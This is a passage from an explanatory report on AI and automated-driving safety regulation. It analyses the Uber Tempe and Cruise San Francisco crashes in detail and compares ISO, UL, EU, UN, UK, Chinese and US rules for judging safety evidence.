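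Other systems already on the market are exempt until their design changes significantly. In the European Union, this exemption covers the whole model line, so a company that lawfully sells one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A private school could therefore buy a camera system in 2029 that never had to meet them.

The boundaries may also move. Secure Privacy (2026), a compliance company, reports that the Commission has promised final guidelines by the end of 2026.

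### What the rules leave out

The European Commission accepts that a thermostat could count as a safety component in some circumstances, particularly where it affects children or vulnerable people. The elderly resident whose language-model agent turned down the heating would be an example. But a smart thermostat usually comes under the EU's radio-equipment law, which lets manufacturers assess its safety themselves. If no outside assessment is required, the thermostat would probably not be high-risk, even if its failure could injure someone.

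None of these standards and laws sets a minimum prediction accuracy for an optimiser outside the high-risk category, or a procedure for approving a retrained model. The building's owner decides how much evidence is enough to approve one. Security rules can protect the software from tampering, and conventional controls can limit the damage it does.

The high-risk classification also determines who must report failures under the AI Act. Providers of high-risk systems must report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days, including deaths, serious harm to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. The planned requirements for machinery must reflect this duty. Designated critical entities must also report major disruptions to their services, whatever the cause. If a camera is not high-risk, its maker has no duty under the Act to report a false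 alert, even if police handcuff four teenagers because of it.

US manufacturers must report dangerous defects in consumer products to the Consumer Product Safety Commission, but a commercial cooling plant is not a consumer product. No national register collects school districts' cancelled alerts either. Luo and colleagues chose to publish the problems at their two plants, but an operator who found the same problems elsewhere would generally have no duty to warn whoever installed the software next.

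## Two crashes after misclassification: Tempe 2018 and San Francisco 2023

An automated driving system (ADS) acts on its own perception, often within a second, whereas a weapon detector sends its output to people who decide what to do. In two crashes in the United States, a car's sensors registered a pedestrian but its software misinterpreted the situation. In Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, aged 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a road. In San Francisco in October 2023, a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, struck a woman whom another car had thrown into its path. The taxi stopped, then dragged her along the street as it tried to pull over.

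### Five and a half seconds in Tempe

Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted a Volvo XC90 with a LiDAR, eight radars, eleven cameras and its own automated driving system (ADS). An operator sat in the driver's seat to take over in an emergency. At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March, the car was driving itself at nearly 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit, on a route that Uber's test cars had covered about 50,000 times. Herzberg was crossing the road from left to right, far from any crosswalk.

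The table follows *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report on the Tempe crash by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the US.

| Seconds before impact | How the ADS classified Herzberg | Path it predicted |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
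| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating several times | Along the left lane and stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

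The ADS never classified her as a pedestrian, and it recorded no sensor or system failure. In the first section's terms, this was an insufficiency, not a fault.

The system predicted an object's path from its class and its earlier positions, called its tracking history. It used the class to assign a likely goal. For example, it expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object, so it treated the object as stationary. Whenever an object's class changed, the system treated the object as new and ignored its tracking history.

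Suppose a person pushing a bicycle crosses a road at 1.5 metres per second. After two seconds of continuous tracking, she has moved three metres sideways, and her direction is obvious. If the software discards those earlier positions, it has only her current one and can't calculate her speed or direction. A tenth of a second later she has moved only 15 centimetres, which is easy to confuse with the laser hitting a different part of her body or bicycle.

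As the table shows, immediately after most changes of class, the system predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. When a class lasted a little longer, the system predicted that she would travel along the left lane, as a car or a cyclist would. Neither prediction had her crossing the road, although her recorded positions, taken together, showed that she was crossing it.

Correct classification alone would not have been enough. The system did not assign pedestrians outside a crosswalk the goal of crossing the road, so it could predict such a crossing only from their observed movement, and only while it kept tracking them as pedestrians. Yet Uber knew about this hazard, since it trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks. Operators told investigators that they encountered such people routinely.

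At 1.5 seconds before impact, the ADS treated Herzberg as a stationary object and planned to steer around her to the right, the direction she was walking. Three-tenths of a second later, that plan was no longer possible.

### Why the car did not brake

Uber had limited how hard the ADS could brake, to 7 metres per second squared, and how quickly the braking could build up, to 5 metres per second cubed. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the system treated the situation as an emergency and suppressed braking for one second. During that second, it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, or the operator took over.

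Uber introduced this delay because it worried about false alarms. The system did not alert the operator when the one-second delay began. When the delay ended, the system braked hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its limits. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, without braking hard to reduce the force of the impact. In Tempe, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

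The recorded speeds allow a rough estimate of the limits' effect. When suppression began, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph and was about 22 metres from her. Braking to a stop from that speed at 7 metres per second squared takes about 27 metres, so the system could not have avoided the collision within its limits. If it had started braking immediately and increased its deceleration at the permitted rate, it would have hit her at about 35 mph. With the faster build-up of 20 metres per second cubed that Uber adopted after the crash, the impact speed would have been about 23 mph. These estimates, which ignore any delay in the brakes, suggest that the slow build-up increased the impact speed, as did the one-second delay.

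The Volvo also had its own emergency braking system, which could detect pedestrians but switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could interfere with each other, and because the car's brake module could not decide between conflicting commands.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its automatic braking switched on and 20 variations in how Herzberg walked. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, and the system's stated speed limit for responding to pedestrians was 43 mph, about the speed the car was travelling. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, provided more independent evidence when it repeated the scenario on a closed course with a dummy. The standard Volvo either avoided the dummy or slowed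 significantly before hitting it.

By the time Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it had moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for whether its system or Volvo's had priority. These changes, which the companies had not made before the crash, allowed the two systems to run together. Uber also ended braking suppression, kept an object's history when its class changed, and let the software predict that pedestrians might cross anywhere. In Uber's own simulation, the revised software recognised Herzberg 4.5 seconds before impact and braked in time. This result is encouraging, but engineers knew about the crash when they revised the software, so the simulation is a weak test of how the car would handle an unfamiliar situation.

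### The operator and the company

The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the ADS because her phone distracted her. The phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, and she looked down toward it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before impact, looked up about one second before, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

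The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact. The investigators estimated that an attentive driver could have stopped in time by braking fully within the next 1.9 seconds. That supports the Board's emphasis on the operator. It also shows how much Uber relied on her, since the company had switched off Volvo's automatic braking and designed its own system to leave the most serious emergencies to a human.

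The Board listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and inadequate measures against complacency as contributing factors, and traced all of them to an inadequate safety culture. The division had more than 1,000 employees but no dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. In autumn 2017, it had gone from two operators in each car to one so that it could run more cars, which removed a second person who might have noticed Herzberg or the operator's phone.

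Uber had cameras facing its operators and had used them to catch 18 people breaking its phone policy. But it checked the recordings infrequently, usually after someone reported a possible violation, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. Reviewing a few random minutes from each shift could have revealed a habit that took up a third of her driving time.

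The Board also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. A safety case for driving on city streets has to allow for impaired pedestrians, because the developer cannot control who crosses the road.

### San Francisco: how the robotaxi lost track of a pedestrian

Most of the public evidence on the San Francisco crash comes from two investigations that Cruise (2024) commissioned and released. The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's dealings with regulators, and the engineering firm Exponent analysed the technical causes. Koopman (2024) combines the two reports' timelines in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* and draws his own safety lessons. He warns that both reports may present Cruise in the most favourable light.

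At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman walked into a crosswalk against the signal. She crossed the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The robotaxi had been accelerating toward the crosswalk because its learned model predicted that she would leave its lane in time. The prediction was right, but Koopman considers the acceleration inconsistent with California's rules on care around pedestrians in crosswalks. The acceleration also left less time to respond to anything unexpected.

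A human-driven Nissan was approaching her in the second lane. The robotaxi's predicted paths for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision, but its planner checked only whether either would conflict with the robotaxi's path. The Nissan hit her at 21.7 mph, carried her forward on its bonnet and roof, and threw her into the robotaxi's lane. By then the ADS was tracking her only intermittently. The robotaxi braked because something was in the road ahead, but hit her at 18.6 mph.

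Exponent calculated that the robotaxi had to begin braking at least 0.78 seconds before contact to avoid the pedestrian completely. She landed in the lane at that same moment, so a system that reacted only to her landing would have needed to respond with no processing delay. The robotaxi sent its braking command 0.25 seconds before contact.

The Nissan's impact was an earlier warning, 2.9 seconds before the robotaxi hit the woman. Exponent concluded that the robotaxi might not have avoided her even if it had reacted to that impact. That conclusion is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own calculation, by which the robotaxi could have started braking two seconds after the Nissan hit her and still stopped in time.

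Exponent's conclusion about human drivers is better supported. The firm allowed two to three seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake, a total of more than 2.9 seconds. But Exponent added that an attentive human would not have kept driving after an impact without finding out what had happened.

### How pulling over caused harm

The robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after it hit the woman, with her underneath, and began to move again about a twentieth of a second later.

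Cruise had programmed its cars' response to a collision to depend on factors such as the other road users involved, the point of impact and the apparent severity. The car stayed where it was in some cases and pulled over in many others. Exponent found that the software located the woman inaccurately and wrongly classified the collision as an impact with the side of the car. As a result, the car pulled over instead of making an emergency stop. Koopman points out that the car's own body blocked much of the LiDAR's view of her.

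The software chose wrongly because it misclassified the collision. It did not have to recognise her as a person to respond correctly, because it applied the same post-collision rules to every object that was not a vehicle.

The car's map also had the wrong label for the edge of the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, where the pullover was supposed to end, but because of the error the software did not accept its position as a suitable place to stop. According to Exponent, a correct map would have kept the car still even though the software had misjudged the collision.

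The car dragged the woman about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Her lower legs were visible to its left-side camera throughout, but the ADS detected them only briefly and did not classify or track them. Her body resisted the car's movement, so one wheel turned at a different speed from the others. The software registered this as degraded operation and stopped the car 8.8 seconds after the first contact. This check on the car's movement limited the harm after perception had failed. Koopman reports that the car might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet.

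A pullover is meant to reach a minimal risk condition by moving the car out of traffic, but it reduces risk only if the space around and under the car is clear. This is hard to confirm after a collision, because a person may be too close to the car for its sensors to detect. Unlike a cooling plant, which can fall back on its old control program, Cruise's car had to interpret the collision correctly to choose a safe fallback.

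If dragging a trapped person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking a lane until someone can check the cameras, the car should move only when the chance that a person is trapped is below one in 10,000. Cruise's software had just braked for an object that it treated as a possible person, and had then hit it. Without evidence of where that object had gone, the software had no basis for putting the chance that low.

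Remote assistance workers connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already pulling over. Koopman argues that the car should have waited for them. He suggests that criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic may have encouraged Cruise to favour moving over waiting. A stationary car can obstruct an ambulance, but here waiting a few seconds would have let a human see and hear evidence of what had happened.

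### What the recall changed

Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 driverless systems. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) describes a defect that could make a car pull over when it should stay still, after hitting a pedestrian who was low on the ground in front of it. The company said a car with the updated software would have stayed still in the circumstances of 2 October.

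Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. If 950 cars each drove 40,000 miles a year, they would cover 38 million miles. They would be expected to have anywhere from almost four such collisions a year to one every two and a half years. Cruise called the crash a "singular incident" in the same filing, but collisions this rare per mile could still injure people regularly if the fleet is large.

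The recall covered the car's behaviour after a collision, but not its acceleration toward the crosswalk or its failure to react when the Nissan hit the woman. NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, had opened a separate investigation into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians, after two reported crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

### Evidence the software already had

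The sensors detected the pedestrian before both crashes. In Tempe, they detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact, but the software, by design, discarded useful evidence each time it changed her class. In San Francisco, the robotaxi's camera captured the Nissan hitting the woman. The software correctly classified and tracked her until shortly after the Nissan struck her, then failed to connect her with the object that the robotaxi hit.

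Longer-range sensors would not have solved either problem. A sensor under the robotaxi might have detected the trapped woman, but the software would still have needed a rule for combining that reading with what had happened seconds earlier. A person who disappears from view beside a moving car is probably still nearby, and a safe system has to allow for that even when it can no longer track them reliably.

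A runtime monitor could have made each car more cautious when its perception was uncertain. In Tempe, it might have slowed the car when a nearby object changed class several times in two seconds. In San Francisco, it might have kept the car still after an impact until the software or a remote worker had accounted for every pedestrian who had recently been nearby. Both rules would sometimes slow or stop a car unnecessarily, and engineers would have to test how often.

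Uber's later testing provides limited evidence that a system can be more cautious without braking hard for false hazards more often. The company reported no increase in such braking after it stopped suppressing emergency braking. But it was then testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, so the result may not apply to faster roads.

People who might have intervened also received information too late. Uber's system alerted its operator 0.2 seconds before impact, and Cruise's remote workers saw the robotaxi only after it had started to pull over. A safety case that relies on human intervention has to show that the person will have enough time to act, as well as the authority.

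### What Cruise did not tell regulators

By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the car had dragged the woman. Staff then briefed several government bodies and, according to Quinn Emanuel, intended to reveal the dragging by playing a 45-second video and waiting for questions. In three meetings, connection problems probably prevented officials from seeing the video fully and clearly, and staff did not describe the dragging aloud. They did discuss the dragging that day with San Francisco's police, fire and transport departments.

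Cruise also left the dragging out of the first two written reports that a federal crash-reporting order required it to file with NHTSA. A paralegal drafted the first report, but Koopman notes that the company's deputy general counsel and communications director had approved a draft narrative that omitted the dragging. Cruise included the dragging in its third report, filed on 2 November, a month after the crash.

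The omission mattered for safety because the dragging revealed the defect. Someone who knew only about the initial impacts could reasonably blame the Nissan's driver and conclude that the robotaxi needed no urgent change. Cruise kept its driverless cars on the road in California until the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended its permits on 24 October. Two days later, Cruise paused its whole driverless fleet.

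The law firm Quinn Emanuel found no intentional deception in Cruise's handling of the October accident (SiliconANGLE, *No intentional deception found in Cruise’s handling of October accident*, 2024), but it blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators. The firm had not interviewed the regulators, so its account of the meetings relies mainly on Cruise's employees and documents. Koopman judges Cruise more harshly, arguing that it repeatedly chose not to volunteer what it knew was its biggest problem.

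Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its employees, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). In 2024, Cruise agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA over its incomplete reports and a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business that December, ending Cruise's plans to return to driverless service.

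## Standards and laws for self-driving vehicles

When Uber's car hit Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, the car industry's main safety standard for electronics covered only faults. Neither that crash nor the one in San Francisco began with a broken sensor. Since the Tempe crash, standards bodies have published four more documents that apply to self-driving cars. All five documents are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding.

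One hazard is enough to compare the standards and laws for self-driving vehicles. Suppose a driverless car is heading west at 50 km/h shortly before sunset, and its perception system misses a pedestrian on a crossing.

### ISO 26262: a camera that freezes

ISO 26262, which adapts the general standard IEC 61508 to road vehicles, covers this hazard only if something has malfunctioned. For example, a frozen camera may keep sending the software an image of the empty crossing from two seconds earlier.

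Engineers rate such a hazard on three scales. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (injuries the victim may not survive). Exposure runs from E1 (a very rare driving situation) to E4 (a common one). Controllability runs from C0 (generally controllable) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control). A table reproduced in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* converts the three ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), from A (lowest) to D (highest). The mildest combinations get no ASIL and are labelled QM (quality management), which means ordinary good engineering is enough.

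If severity and controllability are both above zero, adding them to exposure gives the same result as the table. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B, 7 is A, and anything lower is QM.

| Hazard | Severity | Exposure | Controllability | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen camera in a driverless car near pedestrians | S3 | E4 | C3 | 10 | ASIL D |
| The same fault, counted only in low sun | S3 | E3 | C3 | 9 | ASIL C |
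| The same fault, with a driver who can normally brake in time | S3 | E4 | C2 | 9 | ASIL C |

The exposure rating in the second row is misleadingly low. It covers only driving in low sun, perhaps 3% of driving time, but a frozen camera is just as dangerous at noon. Engineers can lower almost any rating by dividing driving into narrow enough situations, which ISO 26262 warns against.

ASIL D calls for the strictest development methods and a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure per 100 million hours. One way to detect a frozen camera is to number every image. If the number stops increasing, the car can treat the camera as failed. None of these measures helps if the camera keeps sending new images but glare from the sun hides a pedestrian in them.

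### ISO 21448: a camera that works but is dazzled

ISO 21448 is the standard for safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF). It sorts driving scenarios by whether the developers know about them and whether the system behaves hazardously in them. For example, low sun over a crossing is a known hazardous scenario. The developers might make the car slow down in glare, add LiDAR, or remove west-facing streets from the operational design domain (ODD) for the hour before sunset.

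Unknown hazardous scenarios are harder to deal with. For example, a detector might handle low sun and wet roads separately, but fail when the sun reflects off a wet road behind someone carrying a pale umbrella. Developers search for such combinations by driving on real roads, varying simulations and studying reports from the fleet. Each one they find becomes a known scenario they can work on. They can never show that they have found them all, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

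The company decides what "acceptable" means, guided by principles such as doing no worse overall than a competent human driver, or ensuring that the benefits outweigh any new risks. Overall figures can hide higher risk in particular scenarios. For example, a car that halved total pedestrian deaths but doubled those at dusk would appear to meet both principles. Developers therefore divide the overall risk limit into a target for each class of scenario.

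To use invented figures, a company might accept one collision with a pedestrian per 100 million kilometres and allot a tenth of that risk to low sun. That allows one low-sun collision per billion kilometres of total driving. If 3% of driving is in low sun, 30 million of those kilometres are. If the car meets a pedestrian in its path once every 100 low-sun kilometres, it has 300,000 such encounters and can hit someone in at most one.

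Demonstrating that rate with 95% confidence requires about 900,000 encounters without a collision, which would take three billion kilometres of ordinary driving. No company will drive that far before launch, so most of the evidence has to come from simulation and staged tests. The quality of that evidence depends on how closely simulated glare matches real glare.

### Parts that ISO 26262 rates as not safety-relevant

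*The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, by four engineers at the chip company Qualcomm, argues that a component with a QM rating can still need SOTIF analysis. Some engineers conclude from the rating that the analysis is unnecessary.

One example is a driver-assistance feature that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on motorways. The car is on an ordinary road beside a motorway, but its perception system places it on the motorway, so it offers the feature and the driver accepts. Under ISO 26262, the engineers rate the hazard S2 for severity, E2 for exposure and C2 for controllability, which adds up to 6, or QM. They still have to assess the remaining risk under ISO 21448, because severity and controllability are both above zero. The rarity of a situation lowers its ISO 26262 rating but does not remove the hazard from the SOTIF analysis.

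The QM rating also assumes that the driver will make up for the system's mistakes. But a driver who has just accepted the car's offer to steer has little reason to suspect that the offer was a mistake.

The same reasoning applies to the pedestrian in low sun. The paper lists image preprocessing units among the parts that often have a QM rating. Such a unit might adjust the brightness of each picture to suit the sky, as designed, and turn the person on the crossing into a dark smudge. The detector that receives the picture would then be unlikely to detect the person, even though no part has failed.

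A company that skips the analysis because of a QM rating won't know whether the remaining risk is acceptable. This holds even though the paper doesn't show that QM parts cause many dangerous situations, and the engineers in the motorway example only assume that the remaining risk is above the acceptable limit.

### ISO/PAS 8800: the data behind the detector

ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, supplements the two older standards with guidance on trained models and their data, which applies when a hazard can be traced to such a model. Its most useful provision is that each safety requirement must be traceable to the data that supports it, and vice versa.

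For the low-sun hazard, the car might be required to detect an adult at 40 metres when the sun is within ten degrees of the camera's line of sight. The matching data requirement would set how many such images the training set and the separate test set must contain, and how much the images must vary in road surface and in the people's clothing, skin tone and height. If the detector later misses someone at sunset, engineers can use the link between these requirements to check whether the data contained anyone like that person.

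ISO/PAS 8800 also calls for monitoring after release and for new approval of any modified model before it goes back into use. Retraining can introduce errors on inputs that the old model handled correctly (see the first section).

Companies still have to choose the numbers, and they can easily choose badly. As a proof of concept, the Qualcomm engineers offer sample requirements for software that checks whether the car is inside its operational design domain. The software must be right at least 99% of the time, make no more than one false classification in ten hours, and produce at least five confidence scores a second, which comes to 180,000 in ten hours. If each score counts as a classification, 99% accuracy allows 1,800 errors in that time, so the limit of one false classification is 1,800 times stricter than the accuracy requirement.

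Even the stricter limit may not be enough. At 100 km/h, one error in ten hours is one per 1,000 kilometres. To meet the paper's example of an overall target, one undesired event per million kilometres, something else in the car would have to prevent at least 999 of every 1,000 errors from leading to such an event.

### ISO/TS 5083 and UL 4600: the whole car and the whole argument

Mudunuri, Almasri and Fan (2026) write in *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* that ISO 26262 and ISO 21448 are not sufficient for a car that drives itself. ISO/TS 5083 covers the design, verification and validation of the automated driving system (ADS) as a whole, including cybersecurity and monitoring after release. In the low-sun case, engineers would check how the parts work together: whether LiDAR detects the person the camera missed, whether the planner acts on that detection,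 how soon the car slows down, and how the company hears about a near miss.

As Mudunuri and colleagues note, an ISO/TS 5083 safety case is specific to the vehicle's operating environment, so evidence collected in Phoenix would not be enough for Oslo, where the winter sun stays near the horizon for most of the day.

UL 4600 grew out of a talk in April 2018, a month after the Tempe crash. It is a standard for the safety case. "We're not standardizing the product," Philip Koopman, its lead technical contributor, says in Mobility Engineering's *Underwriters Labs Publishes First AV Safety Standard*. The first edition, published in 2020, has 281 pages, most of which cover things a developer might forget, such as lightning striking a moving car, or black tyre tread lying on fresh black tarmac. A company can use any sensors it likes and skip items that don't matter for its vehicle, but it has to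 explain why the result is safe.

An assessor who applied UL 4600 to the low-sun hazard would review the safety case rather than test the car. The assessor would check that the safety case deals with glare, that its claims follow from the evidence, and that the company has a plan for finding out if it was wrong. UL 4600 sets no limit on the number of pedestrians a car may fail to detect. In principle, one company could accept ten times as many collisions as another, and both could conform if they justified their limits. A company that conforms receives no certificate. The assessor can be an employee, although Koopman recommends an outside firm, and the company does not have to tell anyone the result.

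Much of a safety case is unproven at launch, so the plan for testing it afterwards matters most. *The Open Autonomy Safety Case Framework* (Wagner and Carlan, 2024) describes indicators attached to individual claims in the safety case. Lagging indicators, such as crashes, measure harm directly but accumulate slowly. Leading indicators give earlier warning. For driving in low sun, a good leading indicator would be how often LiDAR detects a person the cameras missed. If that rate rises above the one assumed in the safety case, the company may have to take its cars off the road while it looks for the cause.

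Wagner and Carlan, whose employer helps companies build safety cases, think it is unrealistic to demand conclusive proof of safety before launch. They would accept a combination of testing, rigorous engineering, a good safety culture and feedback from use on the road. Given the three billion kilometres cited above, this is probably the only way to launch. But it also means that people on crossings take part in the last stage of validation without their consent, which is a strong reason for someone other than the developer to check the safety case before launch.

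Companies use UL 4600. Its publisher, ULSE, lists Gatik as a user, which runs autonomous delivery trucks in the US and Canada. A bill in the US Congress, the BUILD America 250 Act, would require a safety case for automated trucks that cross state lines.

### Who judges the evidence

| Place | Who judges | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The manufacturer, then the regulator if it investigates | Manufacturer before sale, regulator after | In force, with changes to several standards proposed |
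| European Union | A national approval authority | Before sale, with reporting afterwards | In force since 2022, amended in March 2026 |
| UN regulation | The approval authority of a participating country | Before sale, with monitoring afterwards | Adopted in June 2026, expected to apply from January 2027 |
| United Kingdom | The transport secretary, through government agencies | Before use and throughout it | Act passed in 2024, full scheme planned for the second half of 2027 |
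| China | The industry ministry, with outside test laboratories | Before sale, with duties afterwards | Approved in July 2026, applies from 1 July 2027 |

### The United States and the Cybercab

American carmakers certify their own vehicles against the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which cover equipment such as brakes, lights and mirrors. NHTSA normally examines a car only after it has gone on sale. States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads, and California used this power to suspend Cruise. No federal standard sets a minimum performance for the perception of an automated driving system.

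On 3 September 2026, Tesla put a small number of Cybercabs into commercial service in Austin, Texas. They have no permanent steering wheel, pedals or mirrors, but Tesla certified that they met every applicable standard. NHTSA opened an audit query the day the service began. NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026) puts the number of vehicles at about 1,000 and says the agency will examine how far the certification relied on Tesla deciding that certain standards did not apply.

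Much of the dispute is over which standards are "applicable". Standard 135 requires a foot control for the service brakes. Tesla could argue that this rule has no meaning in a car without a driver, but NHTSA has said publicly that nobody could certify a car without a foot brake to that standard, according to Primary Ignition's *Tesla Cybercab NHTSA Probe Escalates to Sworn Affidavit Demand* (2026). In June 2026, the agency proposed changing the rule for driverless vehicles. Xinhua's *U.S. regulator opens probe into Tesla Cybercab self-certification* (2026) reports that the agency is working on eight such changes and that the old standards stay in force until it finishes.

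A week after opening the query, NHTSA sent Tesla 21 requests for information that it had to answer under oath. In one, NHTSA asked whether Tesla had fitted temporary controls to pass the standards and then removed them, which might break a separate law against disabling required safety equipment. NHTSA moved the deadline from 30 September to 30 October after Tesla asked for eight more weeks. Tesla's public answer, quoted in *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026), was one sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information."

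NHTSA's chief counsel can accept Tesla's claim that its response is confidential or require a public version. After Tesla replied to the audit query, the agency had still not said that the Cybercab failed any standard, according to UA.News' *Tesla asked to classify its response to NHTSA on Cybercab safety*.

Tesla could instead have applied for an exemption. Exemptions are for designs that can't meet certain standards, and they are limited to 2,500 vehicles a year per manufacturer. Self-certification has no such cap and involves no wait. Amazon's robotaxi company Zoox applied for an exemption in August 2025 and received a commercial one, covering parts of eight standards, in July 2026. In return, Zoox had to remove or cover every claim that its vehicles fully complied, according to Centrum.cz's Czech-language article *Cybercab nemá volant ani pedály, Tesla ho přesto sama certifikovala*.

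Federal evidence on whether a Cybercab can see a person against the setting sun comes mostly from crashes, and resolving the pedal dispute will not add to it. NHTSA's crash-reporting order, under which Cruise was penalized, dates from 2021. An amendment that took effect in June 2025 gave companies five days to report serious crashes, including any in which a car driving itself strikes a pedestrian. It moved minor crashes involving automated driving systems to monthly reports, with a threshold of $1,000 in property damage, and stopped requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes that met no reporting criterion other than a vehicle being towed.

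The company would still have to report the low-sun collision. If the pedestrian jumped clear, there would be no crash and no report, even though the detector had made the same mistake. The order therefore collects lagging indicators, such as crashes, while data on leading indicators, such as detector mistakes that don't cause a crash, stays with the company.

### Approval before sale in Europe, and the UN rules

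In the European Union, Regulation 2022/1426 requires a national approval authority to examine a driverless car before it can be sold, usually with the help of a technical testing service. The authority audits the manufacturer's safety management, reviews its safety argument and checks that argument with tests. The 2022 text limited approvals to small series, which for passenger cars means at most 1,500 of each type per year. Member states still decide where the cars may drive.

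Unusually, that text also suggested an indicative numerical target for manufacturers of no more than one death per ten million hours of operation. Showing this with 95% confidence would take about 30 million hours without a death, or five and a half years for 1,000 cars that each ran 15 hours a day. An approval authority therefore has to judge the manufacturer's argument that it will meet the target, because the authority can't verify the figure before launch.

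The UN rules adopted on 24 June 2026 similarly require manufacturers to have an audited safety management system, use test tools of proven credibility, fit data recorders in the cars and monitor them continuously after release. According to WAM's *New global rules clear road for driverless vehicles* (2026), the car must drive at least as well as a competent human. Low sun dazzles humans too, but a competent driver who can't see a crossing slows down, so the car would need to do the same.

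Countries voted on identical rules under two treaties, which differ in whether members recognize each other's approvals. Under the 1958 agreement, a car approved in one participating country can be sold in the others without further checks. The US, China and Canada belong only to the 1998 agreement, which has no such recognition. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports that an official of the UN working party told AFP he expected the rules to enter into force in January 2027. WAM gives a date about a month after the vote, but the official's is more plausible because countries in the 1958 agreement normally have six months to object to a new regulation.

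The same meeting amended about 90 older UN regulations to work for vehicles without driver controls. In the US, driverless commercial service in a car without pedals began before the country had made equivalent changes to its own rules.

### The United Kingdom and China

The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 lets the transport secretary authorise a vehicle as self-driving if it can drive itself safely and legally without human monitoring. The government must write safety principles aimed at making such vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Each authorised vehicle must have a company that is responsible for how it drives. A person in the driving seat is generally immune from prosecution for driving offences while the vehicle is driving itself.

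The Act makes it a crime for these companies to withhold safety information from the authorities or to give them false information. If Cruise had briefed British officials under such a law without mentioning that its car had dragged a woman, its managers would have had to answer for the omission itself, whether or not they meant to deceive. In June 2025 the government said it would bring the full scheme into force in the second half of 2027, with small commercial pilots from spring 2026.

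China's first mandatory standard for automated driving, GB 44721-2026, replaces a recommended standard from 2024. It covers cars that drive themselves while a human stands ready to take over (Level 3) and cars that need no human within set conditions (Level 4), but not automated parking. The system must be at least as safe as a competent and attentive driver. The industry ministry's statement, copied in 内蒙古新闻网's *《智能网联汽车 自动驾驶系统安全要求》强制性国家标准正式发布* (2026), describes three checks. Assessors examine the manufacturer's ability to manage safety and then its safety dossier, and outside laboratories confirm the car's performance on tracks, on roads and in simulation.

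China also specifies a common set of test scenarios, in more detail than the UN rules do. Global Times' *China releases mandatory national standard for autonomous driving system safety* lists 18 vehicle manufacturers among the standard's main drafters, along with technology suppliers such as Huawei and Baidu. These companies know the technology best, but they also have an interest in tests that their own cars can pass.

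China has a separate mandatory standard for driver assistance, GB 47955-2026, which applies from 1 January 2027. Zhang (2026) reports in *China issues mandatory safety standard for driver-assistance systems* that the standard includes rules on data recording, instructions and driver training.

### Independent assessors and fixed tests

Critics of self-certification want an outside body to judge the safety evidence before a driverless car carries passengers. After the Tempe crash, the NTSB recommended that NHTSA require developers testing automated cars on public roads to submit safety assessments, and that NHTSA evaluate them. Cruise's conduct strengthened the critics' argument, since regulators who depend on a company's own account of a crash may not learn the most important fact about it.

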